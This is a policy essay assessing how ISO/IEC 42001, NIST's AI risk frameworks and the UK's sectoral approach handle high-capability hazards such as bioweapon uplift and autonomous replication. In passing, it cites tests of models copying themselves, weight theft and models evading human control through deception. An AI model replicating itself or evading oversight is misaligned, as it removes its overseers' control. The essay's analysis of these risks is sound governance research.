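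Unless a law or contract forbade it, an AI company could accept a 1% chance each year that its model would contribute to a mass-casualty attack. An auditor might be appalled, but the company would still have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine its risks according to the AI system's "domain and application context", the system's intended use, and the organisation's internal and external context. This strongly supports the premise that frameworks that ignore AI capability start from intended use.

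An annex suggests seven sources of risk: complex environments, lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine-learning data, hardware, problems over the system's life cycle, and how mature the technology is. The AI risk guidance has the same seven headings, according to the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023). None of the seven is a model's ability to do something dangerous. The closest is technology maturity, which covers "unknown factors" such as a system's limitations. The annex isn't meant to be exhaustive, so a company may add capability, but it would have to think of doing so without help from the list.

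ISO 31000 has a broader list of factors to consider, including "vulnerabilities and capabilities" and "indicators of emerging risks". "Capabilities" probably doesn't refer to AI models, since the standard applies to every industry and dates from 2018. Still, an analyst could easily use this list to justify including dangerous model capabilities.

Organisations can also identify hazards by looking at other companies' products. ISO/IEC 23894 tells them to review public information about comparable systems on the market, as Ziosi and colleagues note in the 2025 comparison. Several developers have published warnings about biological misuse, so a company that reviews this information would find that hazard quickly. The review doesn't help the first company that builds a model with a new dangerous capability, because no comparable system exists yet.

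The choice of technique matters too. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, looks for ways a system might depart from its design intent, using prompts such as "more" and "less". This works well for a chemical plant with a specified pressure in each pipe, but it's hard to say what would count as a departure for a model whose purpose is to help with anything. A fishbone analysis starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes. An analyst who started from "someone releases an engineered pathogen" could reach "a model gave them the missing expertise" without considering the product's intended use. *Open Problems* cites earlier research that recommends the fishbone method for uncertain AI risks but warns that it handles complicated interactions poorly.

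A company applying ISO/IEC 42001 is most likely to identify the hazard during impact assessment. Clause 6.1.4 requires the company to determine the consequences of its system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse" for people and societies. Because this mandatory step covers misuse, the critics' claim that such frameworks never prompt anyone to look for such hazards is too strong, at least for hazards that involve a malicious user.

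The standard's guidance adds that the company should analyse how people could misuse its systems, but the examples concern access to loans, election interference, deepfakes and biased criminal justice. A company can leave out any part of the guidance without explaining why. It could record "users may request harmful content" as its foreseeable misuse without finding out how much the model would help those users.

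The guidance on testing doesn't fill this gap. It suggests choosing test data that represent "the intended domain of use" and planning to evaluate the system for risks to individuals and societies. A careful company could base a biological uplift study on the second suggestion, but a less careful one could test only whether the assistant answers its customers' questions correctly.

**Analysis, evaluation and treatment.** The requirements are stricter once the hazard is on the list. The company must assess the consequences and, "where applicable", the realistic likelihood. It must then compare the result with its criteria, choose controls and get designated managers to approve any remaining risk. Nobody outside the company has to approve it.

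The company must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". A much more capable model is surely a significant change, so this clause could trigger a new assessment, though the company decides what counts as significant. The corresponding clause for impact assessments mentions only changes that "are proposed to occur". Read literally, it wouldn't cover an ability that appeared unexpectedly during training. This may just be loose drafting, but the gap would matter because the impact assessment is the step that requires the company to consider misuse.

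Autonomous replication is harder to include because it can happen without misuse. A company might put it under "predictable failures", which the guidance suggests documenting, or under the level of automation. The guidance covers weight theft more directly. It lists "model stealing" as a security threat to consider throughout the system's life cycle, though it doesn't connect the level of protection to what a thief could do with the model.

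So the standard allows a company to address the bioweapon hazard at every step. But a company that never measures what its model can do may still comply, as long as it considers misuse in some form.

### What a certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for determining how far an organisation meets the audit criteria. For a 42001 certificate, those criteria cover the management system. An auditor can check that the organisation has a documented method for assessing risk, that it has carried out an impact assessment, that managers have approved the remaining risk, and that staff follow its written procedures.

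The company does the assessments itself. Schellman, a firm that certifies companies against the standard, describes how its client StackAware carried out the risk assessment, impact assessment and risk treatment. StackAware then hired Schellman to certify the completed system.

The standard doesn't require the auditor to run the model, measure how much it helps a novice, or try to get around its safeguards. A certificate therefore doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, or that an expert outside the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The same is true of management-system standards in other fields, and is a problem only if people read the certificate as a safety rating.

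Auditors have some grounds for challenging weak work. The standard requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and it requires the people involved to be competent. An auditor could reasonably ask how a company reached a valid estimate of the risk of biological misuse without testing for it. But the auditor would need to know enough about biology and language models to ask. The standard also sets no minimum test that would settle a disagreement between the auditor and the company.

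### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO 42001 certificate from Schellman, and called itself one of the first frontier AI labs to do so (Anthropic, 2025). It described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating potential risks, but didn't specify in the announcement which models or activities the certificate covered.

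Anthropic already had a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to what its models can do, and kept it after getting the certificate. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under that policy in May 2025.

ISO/IEC 42001 was never supposed to work alone. Its introduction invites organisations to combine it with other frameworks, and an annex discusses using it alongside standards for particular sectors. For example, a company that makes AI for medical devices might also use ISO 13485, a quality standard for that industry. Anthropic may not have considered ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient for catastrophic risks, but combining it with the Responsible Scaling Policy is a sensible division of labour, in which the policy supplies the specialist knowledge and the management system makes sure that people do what they have promised.

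The analogy breaks down because Anthropic wrote the specialist part, its own policy, and can change it. An outside committee writes a medical-device standard, and competitors can follow the same one. A competitor with no such policy could also get a 42001 certificate, and a customer comparing the two certificates might see no difference.

Anthropic's arrangement shows that outsiders can't tell from the certificate whether a company's risk management covers catastrophic risk. It doesn't show a gap in Anthropic's own risk management.

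### Audit intervals and the pace of progress

Even a good assessment goes out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here is the time a skilled human would take, and the estimate is for tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time.

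ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at "planned intervals" but lets the company choose the interval. Suppose a company audits its process once a year. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks its best model can handle would grow about tenfold between audits (12 / 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, and 2<sup>3.3</sup> ≈ 10). If the model could handle three-hour tasks at one audit, the company's best model could handle tasks of about 30 hours by the next.

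The standards change much more slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, according to the comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, so the review of ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, would fall around the end of 2028. Further delay can follow a review. Genorma, a third-party catalogue of standards, lists the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 as a "standard to be revised" from 11 October 2024, more than six and a half years after publication.

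| Interval | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 4-fold |
| 5 years | about 100,000-fold | about 1,000-fold |

The five-year figures are too uncertain to use as forecasts. A modest change in the assumed doubling time makes the two columns differ by a factor of about 100, and a trend this steep may not last five years. The one-year figure is much less sensitive to that assumption, but it's still an extrapolation.

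Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model that can complete software tasks ten times as long won't necessarily give ten times as much help with a pathogen, and the laboratory trials show that scores on computer-based tests can be only loosely related to success in the lab. The arithmetic supports only the conclusion that an assessment of a model's abilities could be badly out of date within a year.

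A slow review cycle isn't necessarily a defect in a standard that describes only a process, because advice such as "compare the estimate with your criteria" will be as good in 2028 as it was in 2018. The five-year cycle would matter much more if ISO wrote specific capability tests or thresholds into the standard, since these could become obsolete before the next review. The annual audit isn't the only safeguard, because companies are also supposed to reassess risk after a significant change. If a company treated every new model as a significant change, the fixed audit and review schedules would matter little.

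### What company policies lack

The best defence of the ISO approach is that its process is general enough to cover any hazard, and that it requires things AI companies' own policies often leave out. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an October 2025 comparison led by Oxford researchers, gives this defence considerable support.

Ziosi and colleagues compared the frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards including ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51. They left ISO/IEC 42001 out of the detailed comparison because it covers much more than risk management. Their findings therefore concern the process in ISO 31000 and can't show how well certified companies perform.

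Researchers found that company policies mostly start with a fixed list of catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The ISO standards instead describe how to search for risks by considering their sources, possible events and the limits of what the organisation knows. A fixed list works very well for the hazards on it, but a company that relied entirely on its list could miss a new kind of hazard, however carefully it tested for the old ones.

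The policies also rarely explained how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. If a company has one threshold for biological weapons and another for automated AI research, it may be impossible to tell whether they represent similar levels of risk. Risk standards require this reasoning to be explicit. They also put more emphasis on giving risk management enough resources, justifying the criteria and checking whether the whole system works.

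Ziosi and colleagues also found weaknesses in the standards, which were often abstract and not designed for frontier AI. The company policies had practical features that the general standards lacked, such as capability thresholds and early warning signs that lead to more thorough testing. General risk standards also rarely include the kind of outside testing that some companies describe. The researchers recommended combining the two approaches.

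*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes the defence harder to accept in full. It sorts unsolved problems by whether they come from scientific disagreement, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to apply accepted methods. It puts the failure to list foreseeable misuse in the last group, which favours the defenders.

But they class several other problems as a poor fit with established methods, including finding unknown sources of risk, identifying events with no historical precedent, and using capability tests to inform risk decisions. All three are central to handling hazards that appear only at high capability. A process can include an identification step without giving analysts a reliable way to identify something that has never happened before.

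The same paper gives one good reason to keep assessing absolute levels of risk, as the standards require. Many AI companies look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the previous model or a competitor's product, it can rise with every release. Suppose each model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, and the company considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases the risk is 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6 times its original level, although every release passed. A fixed limit on total risk would catch this cumulative increase.

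### Filling in the process

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to supply the content that the ISO process may lack.

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Ideally, a regulator would set this as a probability and a severity per year. The developer then pairs key risk indicators, which measure danger (for example, by the model's score on a test of hacking ability), with key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator passes a set level, its paired control indicator must also reach a set level. If it can't, development stops until it can.

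In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

The same method works for the bioweapon hazard. Suppose ten would-be attackers a year ask a model for help. Without it, each has a one in 100,000 chance of success, and with its full help each has a one in 1,000 chance. If the safeguards block a share *c* of the attackers, the added risk per year is approximately

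10 × (0.001 − 0.00001) × (1 − *c*) ≈ 0.01 × (1 − *c*).

If the developer tolerates an added risk of one in 10,000 per year, *c* must be at least 0.99, so the safeguards have to stop at least 99% of attackers. If the next model raises an assisted attacker's chance to one in 100, the added risk becomes about 0.1 × (1 − *c*), and the safeguards have to stop at least 99.9%. The intended use, the customers and the number of attackers are the same, so the required safeguards have changed only because the model is more capable.

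This approach puts a capability trigger inside a conventional risk process. It also uses information about attackers and safeguards that a simple capability threshold might leave out. It would be compatible with ISO/IEC 42001, which lets companies design their own criteria and controls.

Campos and colleagues also recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for unlisted hazards by exploring a model without restricting themselves to known categories of risk. One of their examples is a model that can read very long documents. Such a model could pick up dangerous biological knowledge from papers that a user supplies, so removing those papers from the training data would achieve less than the developer might have expected.

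Timing is another strength of the proposal. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of the preparation before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to release. Testing would then continue during training and after release, at intervals that depend on both elapsed time and computation used. This schedule would suit fast progress much better than a yearly review.

The main weakness is that nobody knows how many people would try to use a model to make a pathogen, or how much it would improve their chances, and the required safeguards depend heavily on both. If there were 100 attackers instead of ten, the second model's safeguards would need to stop 99.99% of them. Campos and colleagues suggest getting estimates from structured surveys of experts, but acknowledge that linking capabilities to risk this way remains difficult. In the wet-lab forecasts, experts predicted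 completion rates several times too high, so a risk estimate based on their judgement could easily be off by more than the difference in risk between an acceptable model and an unacceptable one.

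## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Campos and colleagues' method works only if somebody decides how much risk is tolerable. The main American framework, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), also leaves that decision to the company. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it doesn't lead to a certificate, so there is no auditor to satisfy.

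The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and organisational culture, and applies throughout the other three. An organisation uses Map to work out what a system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong. It uses Measure to test for those risks and track them, and Manage to decide what to do about them, including whether to go ahead with the system. Measure takes its list of risks from Map, so an organisation probably won't measure a risk it hasn't mapped.

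Here is how two companies might apply the functions to the same general-purpose assistant, which could help a novice make a pathogen.

| Function | A diligent company | A hurried company |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Gives a named executive the power to stop a training run | Publishes a commitment to responsible AI |
| Map | Asks what a malicious stranger could do with the model | Lists customer support and the people who will use it |
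| Measure | Runs an uplift study | Checks the accuracy of answers to customers |
| Manage | Holds the model back until its safeguards work | Adds a line to the terms of service |

Both companies could truthfully claim to have used the framework.

NIST calls the framework "use-case agnostic", meaning that organisations as different as a hospital and a toy manufacturer can follow the same process. Each organisation still needs a particular use in mind, because it ranks its own risks "within a given context of use". This is awkward for the developer of a general-purpose model, since, as NIST acknowledges, developers "often will not have information about how the system may be used".

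NIST suggests that systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data may deserve lower initial priority than systems that deal with people. This is sensible for a program that sorts weather readings, but it suits high-capability hazards particularly badly. A coding agent on a developer's own servers also deals mostly with computers, and it is a much more likely candidate for autonomous replication than a chatbot on a shop's website. However, a careful reader wouldn't apply this advice to a large language model, because its training data usually contains plenty of personal information. NIST also notes that systems without human users can have downstream safety implications.

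### A rule for stopping, but no limit

NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". This is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere in the framework that organisations should stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risk, for example where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risk sufficiently.

The second passage is stronger than its counterpart in ISO 31000, which lists stopping the activity as just one option. It also covers both development and deployment, so following it could mean halting a training run, or a company's internal use of a model, long before there is a product.

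People might be able to see NIST's other two examples of unacceptable risk, which are imminent harm and severe harm that is already happening, but a catastrophic risk has to be estimated beforehand. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk is "present" once it exceeds what the organisation is willing to accept. The rule for stopping then depends on the risk tolerance that NIST declined to prescribe. NIST can't have meant that a catastrophic risk is present whenever its probability is above zero, even though it defines risk as a combination of probability and consequences, because that would stop nearly every general-purpose model and many chemical plants.

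Suppose three companies each have a model with a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. The first tolerates a chance of up to one in 1,000, so it continues. The second tolerates only one in 100,000, so it stops. The third continues because it has never tested for the risk and has no estimate. The rule therefore restrains only the company that was already the most cautious.

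The framework helps the third company least. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low, so the company can't treat a lack of tests as evidence that the risk is low. But the company can't learn from this warning which test to run or what result should worry it.

The rule still has some use once somebody has recognised the risk. An employee with alarming test results could point to it, and a company would be embarrassed to call a risk catastrophic in writing and then keep going. But to recognise the risk, a company would need a test fixed in advance, such as a level of uplift in a trial above which it treats the risk as present.

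NIST partly concedes the point, allowing that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where the problems of specifying a risk tolerance remain unsolved. If Koessler and colleagues are right that risk estimates are still unreliable, the most advanced models are a clear example of such a case.

### The evidence rule

The 2023 framework is meant to be general, so its companion for generative AI is a fairer place to look for specific hazards. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) shares its main title with the original and is usually known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. NIST wrote it to carry out part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false statements, loss of privacy, harmful bias, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)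 weapons.

The profile's list of risks doesn't include autonomous replication, and the framework's neutrality about use can't explain the omission. The profile covers models as well as applications, and in it NIST accepts that risks can arise during development and can come from the design, training or operation of the model itself. A model copying itself would easily fit these descriptions.

A better explanation is that NIST limited the profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time, and left out "speculative risks" that might arise in "more advanced, future" systems. This is an inference, because the profile doesn't mention replication. But in mid-2024 replication looked like the kind of risk NIST was excluding, since agents in ARC Evals' 2023 tests had managed only the easiest of the tasks relevant to it.

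However, the evidence on bioweapons looked much the same. The profile's section on CBRN weapons opens with the words "In the future". It cites research that found "minimal assistance" from language models beyond what a search engine provides, and links to the RAND and OpenAI studies from January 2024. NIST therefore included one hazard and left out the other, although early studies had found very little in both cases.

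Perhaps NIST was following the executive order, which mentions CBRN weapons in its definition of a dual-use model. But the definition also mentions models that could evade human control through deception. The rule seems to have left NIST a lot of discretion over what counted as speculative.

The profile covers part of the replication problem under information security, where NIST lists the automated discovery and exploitation of software weaknesses, along with attacks that compromise the confidentiality of model weights. Air and colleagues at Palisade later tested a replication sequence that began with breaking into another machine. A company that tested its model's hacking skills because of the profile would therefore learn something useful about replication, even if it never considered replication itself.

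There is a decent case for an evidence rule. A future AI system might do so many things that a company trying to assess them all would probably do it badly. NIST would also lose credibility if it issued detailed guidance on dangers that never occurred. And NIST has said that future updates might add more risks.

The safety of such a rule depends on how quickly NIST updates the profile. In Palisade's tests, one Claude model rarely produced working copies, but another released nine months later usually did. By early December 2026, the profile was more than 28 months old. A hazard that grows this fast can be too speculative to include in one edition and become a practical problem before the next. If NIST rewrote the profile today under the same rule, autonomous replication would probably qualify for inclusion.

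### What the profile recommends on bioweapons

NIST published a draft of the profile in April 2024. In June, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons, submitted comments. It cited four of the draft's actions on CBRN weapons, all about training data. NIST wanted companies to have policies for keeping CBRN information out of the data, to consider the problem when setting rules for data collection, to assess how much such information the data contained, and to review the data for it.

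The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought the category "CBRN information" was too broad because it would include general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature, and such facts hardly add to the danger. It also thought the category was too narrow, because a model could be dangerous without revealing sensitive information, for example by running laboratory robots that make a pathogen from scratch. A model that tutored a novice through practical work would also be doing more than giving access to information. The centre proposed a category called "CBRN Capabilities" instead, and wanted companies to test for current and future capabilities at every stage from before training to after release.

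It also had a good example of why filtering the training data isn't enough. As a precaution, the developers of Evo, an AI model for biological design, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. They also published the model's weights, and less than a month later somebody had trained Evo further on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect people. These viruses are widely used in gene therapy, so the episode wasn't sinister, but it showed that anyone who has the weights can train the model on the kind of data its developer left out.

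The centre was also less reassured by OpenAI's study than NIST was. Experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five aspects of attack planning that OpenAI measured, though the gains weren't statistically significant. If GPT-4 made no difference and the five results were independent, all five would be positive about one time in 32. The same people did all five, so the results weren't independent and chance would produce this pattern more often than that. Still, the results are weak evidence of a small effect, and NIST's phrase "minimal assistance" makes that evidence easy to overlook.

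NIST made some of the changes the centre wanted. The final profile changed the category's name to "CBRN Information or Capabilities" but kept the four kinds of weapon together. Its suggested actions also go well beyond training data. NIST suggests that before developing highly capable models, companies plan periodic tests for CBRN misuse and set a policy for responding to the results. It also suggests that they set minimum thresholds for approving deployment and have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

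This is a capability trigger in a supposedly capability-agnostic framework. A company that took it seriously would plan its search for the bioweapon hazard before training the model, earlier than ISO/IEC 42001 would lead it to. The claim that such frameworks have no trigger that tightens duties as capability rises is therefore too strong for the profile, even though these are suggestions rather than duties.

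The trigger is weak, however, because NIST doesn't define "highly capable" or supply the thresholds, and the test plan is one of about 200 suggested actions. A company that read NIST's summary of the early studies could also reasonably conclude that the plan wasn't urgent. Later uplift studies make that summary look out of date, at least for computer-based work.

### Guidance that starts from capability

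NIST's next attempt defined its scope by what a model can do instead of how it is used. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, is the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST. It covers models that perform very well at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety, and models that someone could easily modify to do so. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore doesn't exempt it if someone else could easily undo that training.

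The draft sets seven objectives for developers: to identify how people might misuse the model, plan how to manage the risk of misuse, protect the model from theft where necessary, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose what they have done.

Like Ziosi and colleagues, the U.S. AI Safety Institute treats outside conditions as part of the risk. It also warns that a worrying result on a cheap benchmark may not hold up under more realistic conditions. This is a sensible way to handle the dispute over capability and context. Capability determines which models a developer must examine closely, and context then helps the developer estimate how dangerous those models are.

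AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, not accidental harm, so it would not apply to a model that copied itself without instructions. It also addresses only marginal risk, so total risk could gradually rise with every release if developers use the previous model as their baseline.

Industry groups had different complaints about the first draft, released in July 2024. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, argued that the institute should acknowledge the limits of methods for measuring misuse risk and label its practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. This was a fair point, and the institute partly addressed it. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft drew on comments from more than 70 experts and added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cybersecurity.

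Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked AISI to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, and gave chatbots as an example of the second kind. Chatbots are an odd example, because it is predictable that somebody will ask one for help with a weapon, even though a particular person's use may be unpredictable.

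Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models* in 2023 and updated it in 2025. The profile keeps NIST's four functions and adds guidance under each for developers of large models. Under Map, developers set thresholds for unacceptable risk and assess whether the model could have catastrophic effects. Under Measure, they test for hazardous capabilities, including with red teams. Under Manage, they decide at each major stage whether to continue, and stop if the risk is unacceptable.

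Barrett and colleagues also advise developers of the most advanced models to increase training compute in limited steps, for example no more than threefold at a time, and to test after each step. A developer planning to use 20 times as much compute as before might test at three times and nine times the old level before using the full amount. If a dangerous ability appeared partway, the developer could notice it before finishing the largest model. Testing in steps wouldn't help much with an ability that appeared suddenly within the last step, but it is far better than testing only at the end.

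The Berkeley profile also partly solves the problem with NIST's rule for stopping, because the developer has to decide beforehand what level of risk would make it stop, though the developer still chooses that level.

### Adaptable, or in need of replacement?

Of these extensions, the Berkeley profile is the better evidence that the framework is adaptable. Barrett and colleagues covered dangerous capabilities without redefining risk or abandoning the four functions, so the framework can evidently represent these hazards. AI 800-1 is slight evidence that the framework needed replacing, since the institute organised it around seven new objectives instead of the four functions, though the institute suggests using it alongside the framework.

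But almost everything that deals specifically with high capability came from the additions. The 2023 framework doesn't specify capability tests, when to run them during training or which results should make a developer stop. Its adaptability is little evidence that it can handle these risks, because even a framework with no guidance at all could be adapted by adding some.

A company that already organises its work around NIST's functions can adopt the Berkeley profile without rebuilding its whole process, and its engineers and lawyers will already share a vocabulary. These are good reasons to keep the framework, but it would handle high-capability hazards much better if adopting it also meant adopting additions such as the Berkeley profile. For now, a company can ignore them and still say that it follows NIST.

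### Where the revision stands

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to revise the framework. The changes NIST mentions are removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes relates to what models can do, though NIST may make others as well.

As of early December 2026, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* described version 1.0 as "being revised" and offered no replacement. The page also announced an April 2026 concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. This profile would start from the setting in which people use AI, much as the original framework does.

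Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed in March 2025. A later update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guidelines as still an active initiative in August 2025.

NIST's newest work on highly capable models is in documents separate from the framework. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued with the US security agencies NSA and CISA in October 2026, offers voluntary advice on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. These incidents could include autonomous replication, which the Generative AI Profile left out.

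In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft about measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "AI". Good guidance on uplift could help companies better tell when a catastrophic risk is present, but they would still have to choose how much uplift is too much.

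## The UK's use-based approach

ISO and NIST leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. In March 2023 the British government proposed relying on regulators instead. Its white paper, *AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach*, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right. For example, the medicines regulator would apply them to AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority to AI in banks. The government proposed no new AI regulator and gave the existing ones no legal duty to follow the principles.

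The white paper attached no rules to the technology itself. In one of its examples, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop shouldn't face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept this premise in its 2024 response to the public consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which attributes the level of risk to "where and how AI is used". This is about as capability-agnostic as a framework can be, since what a regulator may do about a system depends on the sector in which it is used.

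### The case for regulating use

Suppose a language model gets one answer in a hundred wrong. A clothes shop that uses it to answer 10,000 refund queries will mislead about 100 customers and have to apologise, while a hospital that uses it to calculate 10,000 doses will get about 100 wrong. A single accuracy rule for the model would be too strict for the shop or too lax for the hospital. The medicines regulator also knows much more than a general AI regulator would about how hospitals catch a wrong dose.

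The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about deliberate misuse in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The text can look the same as honest marketing. The dangerous part is the link or attachment, which may never pass through the model. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing persuasive emails at all. Email providers and browsers are much better placed to stop the attack because they can check who sent the message and where the link goes. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse mostly belong outside the model.

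Restrictions on models can also place a heavy burden on honest users. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day, ten of them with bad intentions, and a filter blocks 90% of the bad questions and 1% of the rest. It will stop nine bad questions and refuse about 10,000 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but bad questions are surely rare. That burden would be clearly unjustified if the harm were phishing, but it might be justified if the harm were a pathogen that could kill millions. The argument from burden is therefore weakest for the most severe hazards.

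In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor gave a broader defence. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would give societies time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. They are sceptical of trying to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them, because they think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies.

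Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the British approach, according to DSIT, though companies that build models have a reason to like rules that fall mostly on their customers. In May 2024 the Commons science committee also judged the sectoral approach right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

### Harms without a regulated user

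Regulating use works only if the user has a regulator, as hospitals and banks do. A novice who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen has none. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime in the UK, so the law covers this use, but the police can act only once they know about it. No sector regulator has an obvious reason to check beforehand what a novice could learn from the chatbot.

Supporters of the UK's approach can point to synthetic DNA screening, which DSIT named as a priority for 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of defence outside the AI model. It is a good policy, but DNA suppliers still depend on others to tell them what new models can do.

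Only the developer can do much about the ability itself. A bank that licenses a model to summarise loan files can send it questions and read the answers, but it usually can't inspect the training data, retrain the model or see what other customers are asking. It also has no reason to hire virologists to test the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that safety isn't a property of a model, but a model's abilities are, and somebody has to measure them. The two researchers partly agree, since their 2024 essay recommends that red teams, who attack models to find weaknesses, focus on giving early warning of what adversaries might soon do. They therefore disagree with supporters of capability rules mainly about whether to restrict a model after measuring it.

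The argument from slow adoption has a different weakness. Slow adoption across the economy gives little protection against a hazard that requires only one user. Hospitals may well take decades to reorganise around AI, but an attacker can open an account on the day a model comes out.

Some dangers can also arise before a model's public deployment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems as examples. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

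Internal use of AI counts as use, but the UK's approach also needs a regulator to oversee it. A company that runs coding agents on its own servers has no sector regulator that specialises in the risks involved.

### What the government conceded

DSIT accepted much of this criticism in its response, eleven months after announcing the policy. It still thought regulating use was better for the large majority of AI systems. But it conceded that this approach "may miss significant risks" from highly capable general-purpose models, and that their developers might not be held to account.

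DSIT argued that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that it doesn't fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that a flaw in one model might harm several sectors at once. For example, if healthcare and recruitment software both used the same biased model, each regulator might see only part of the problem.

Existing rules also tend to apply to deployers, the organisations that use a model to provide a product or service, which may be poorly placed to assess the model. DSIT gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from another British company. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate because it relies on a foreign company's model that was trained on biased employment data. The candidate brings a discrimination claim, and equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it had no part in training the model.

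The last reason is that a model's capabilities can come as a surprise. DSIT noted that developers "do not always know which capabilities a model may exhibit before testing", and that capabilities that emerge unpredictably could expose further gaps in regulation. A deployer has little chance of discovering capabilities that even the developer doesn't know about.

DSIT proposed future binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. To decide which models to cover, it suggested "dynamic thresholds" that could change as the technology advanced. These would be based on forecasts of capability that use training compute and benchmark tests in risky subjects as proxies.

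The two proxies would complement each other. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, so a regulator could use it to decide which projects to watch. Benchmark results come later but give more direct evidence of what a model can do. DSIT thought the two together predicted capability reasonably well for the time being, though how well computation predicts it alone is disputed. A moving threshold can keep up with rapid improvements in models better than a fixed one, but it makes it harder for a developer to know a year ahead whether the rules will apply.

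### Breadth of use and dangerous ability

DSIT's reasons for this admission mix two separate arguments, one about how widely people use a model and one about what the model can do. Either problem can arise without the other, so the admission doesn't prove that use-based frameworks miss hazards that appear only at high capability.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability** | A spam filter | A mediocre, biased model behind thousands of hiring and healthcare tools |
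| **Dangerous ability** | A specialised tool for designing viruses | A leading general-purpose model |

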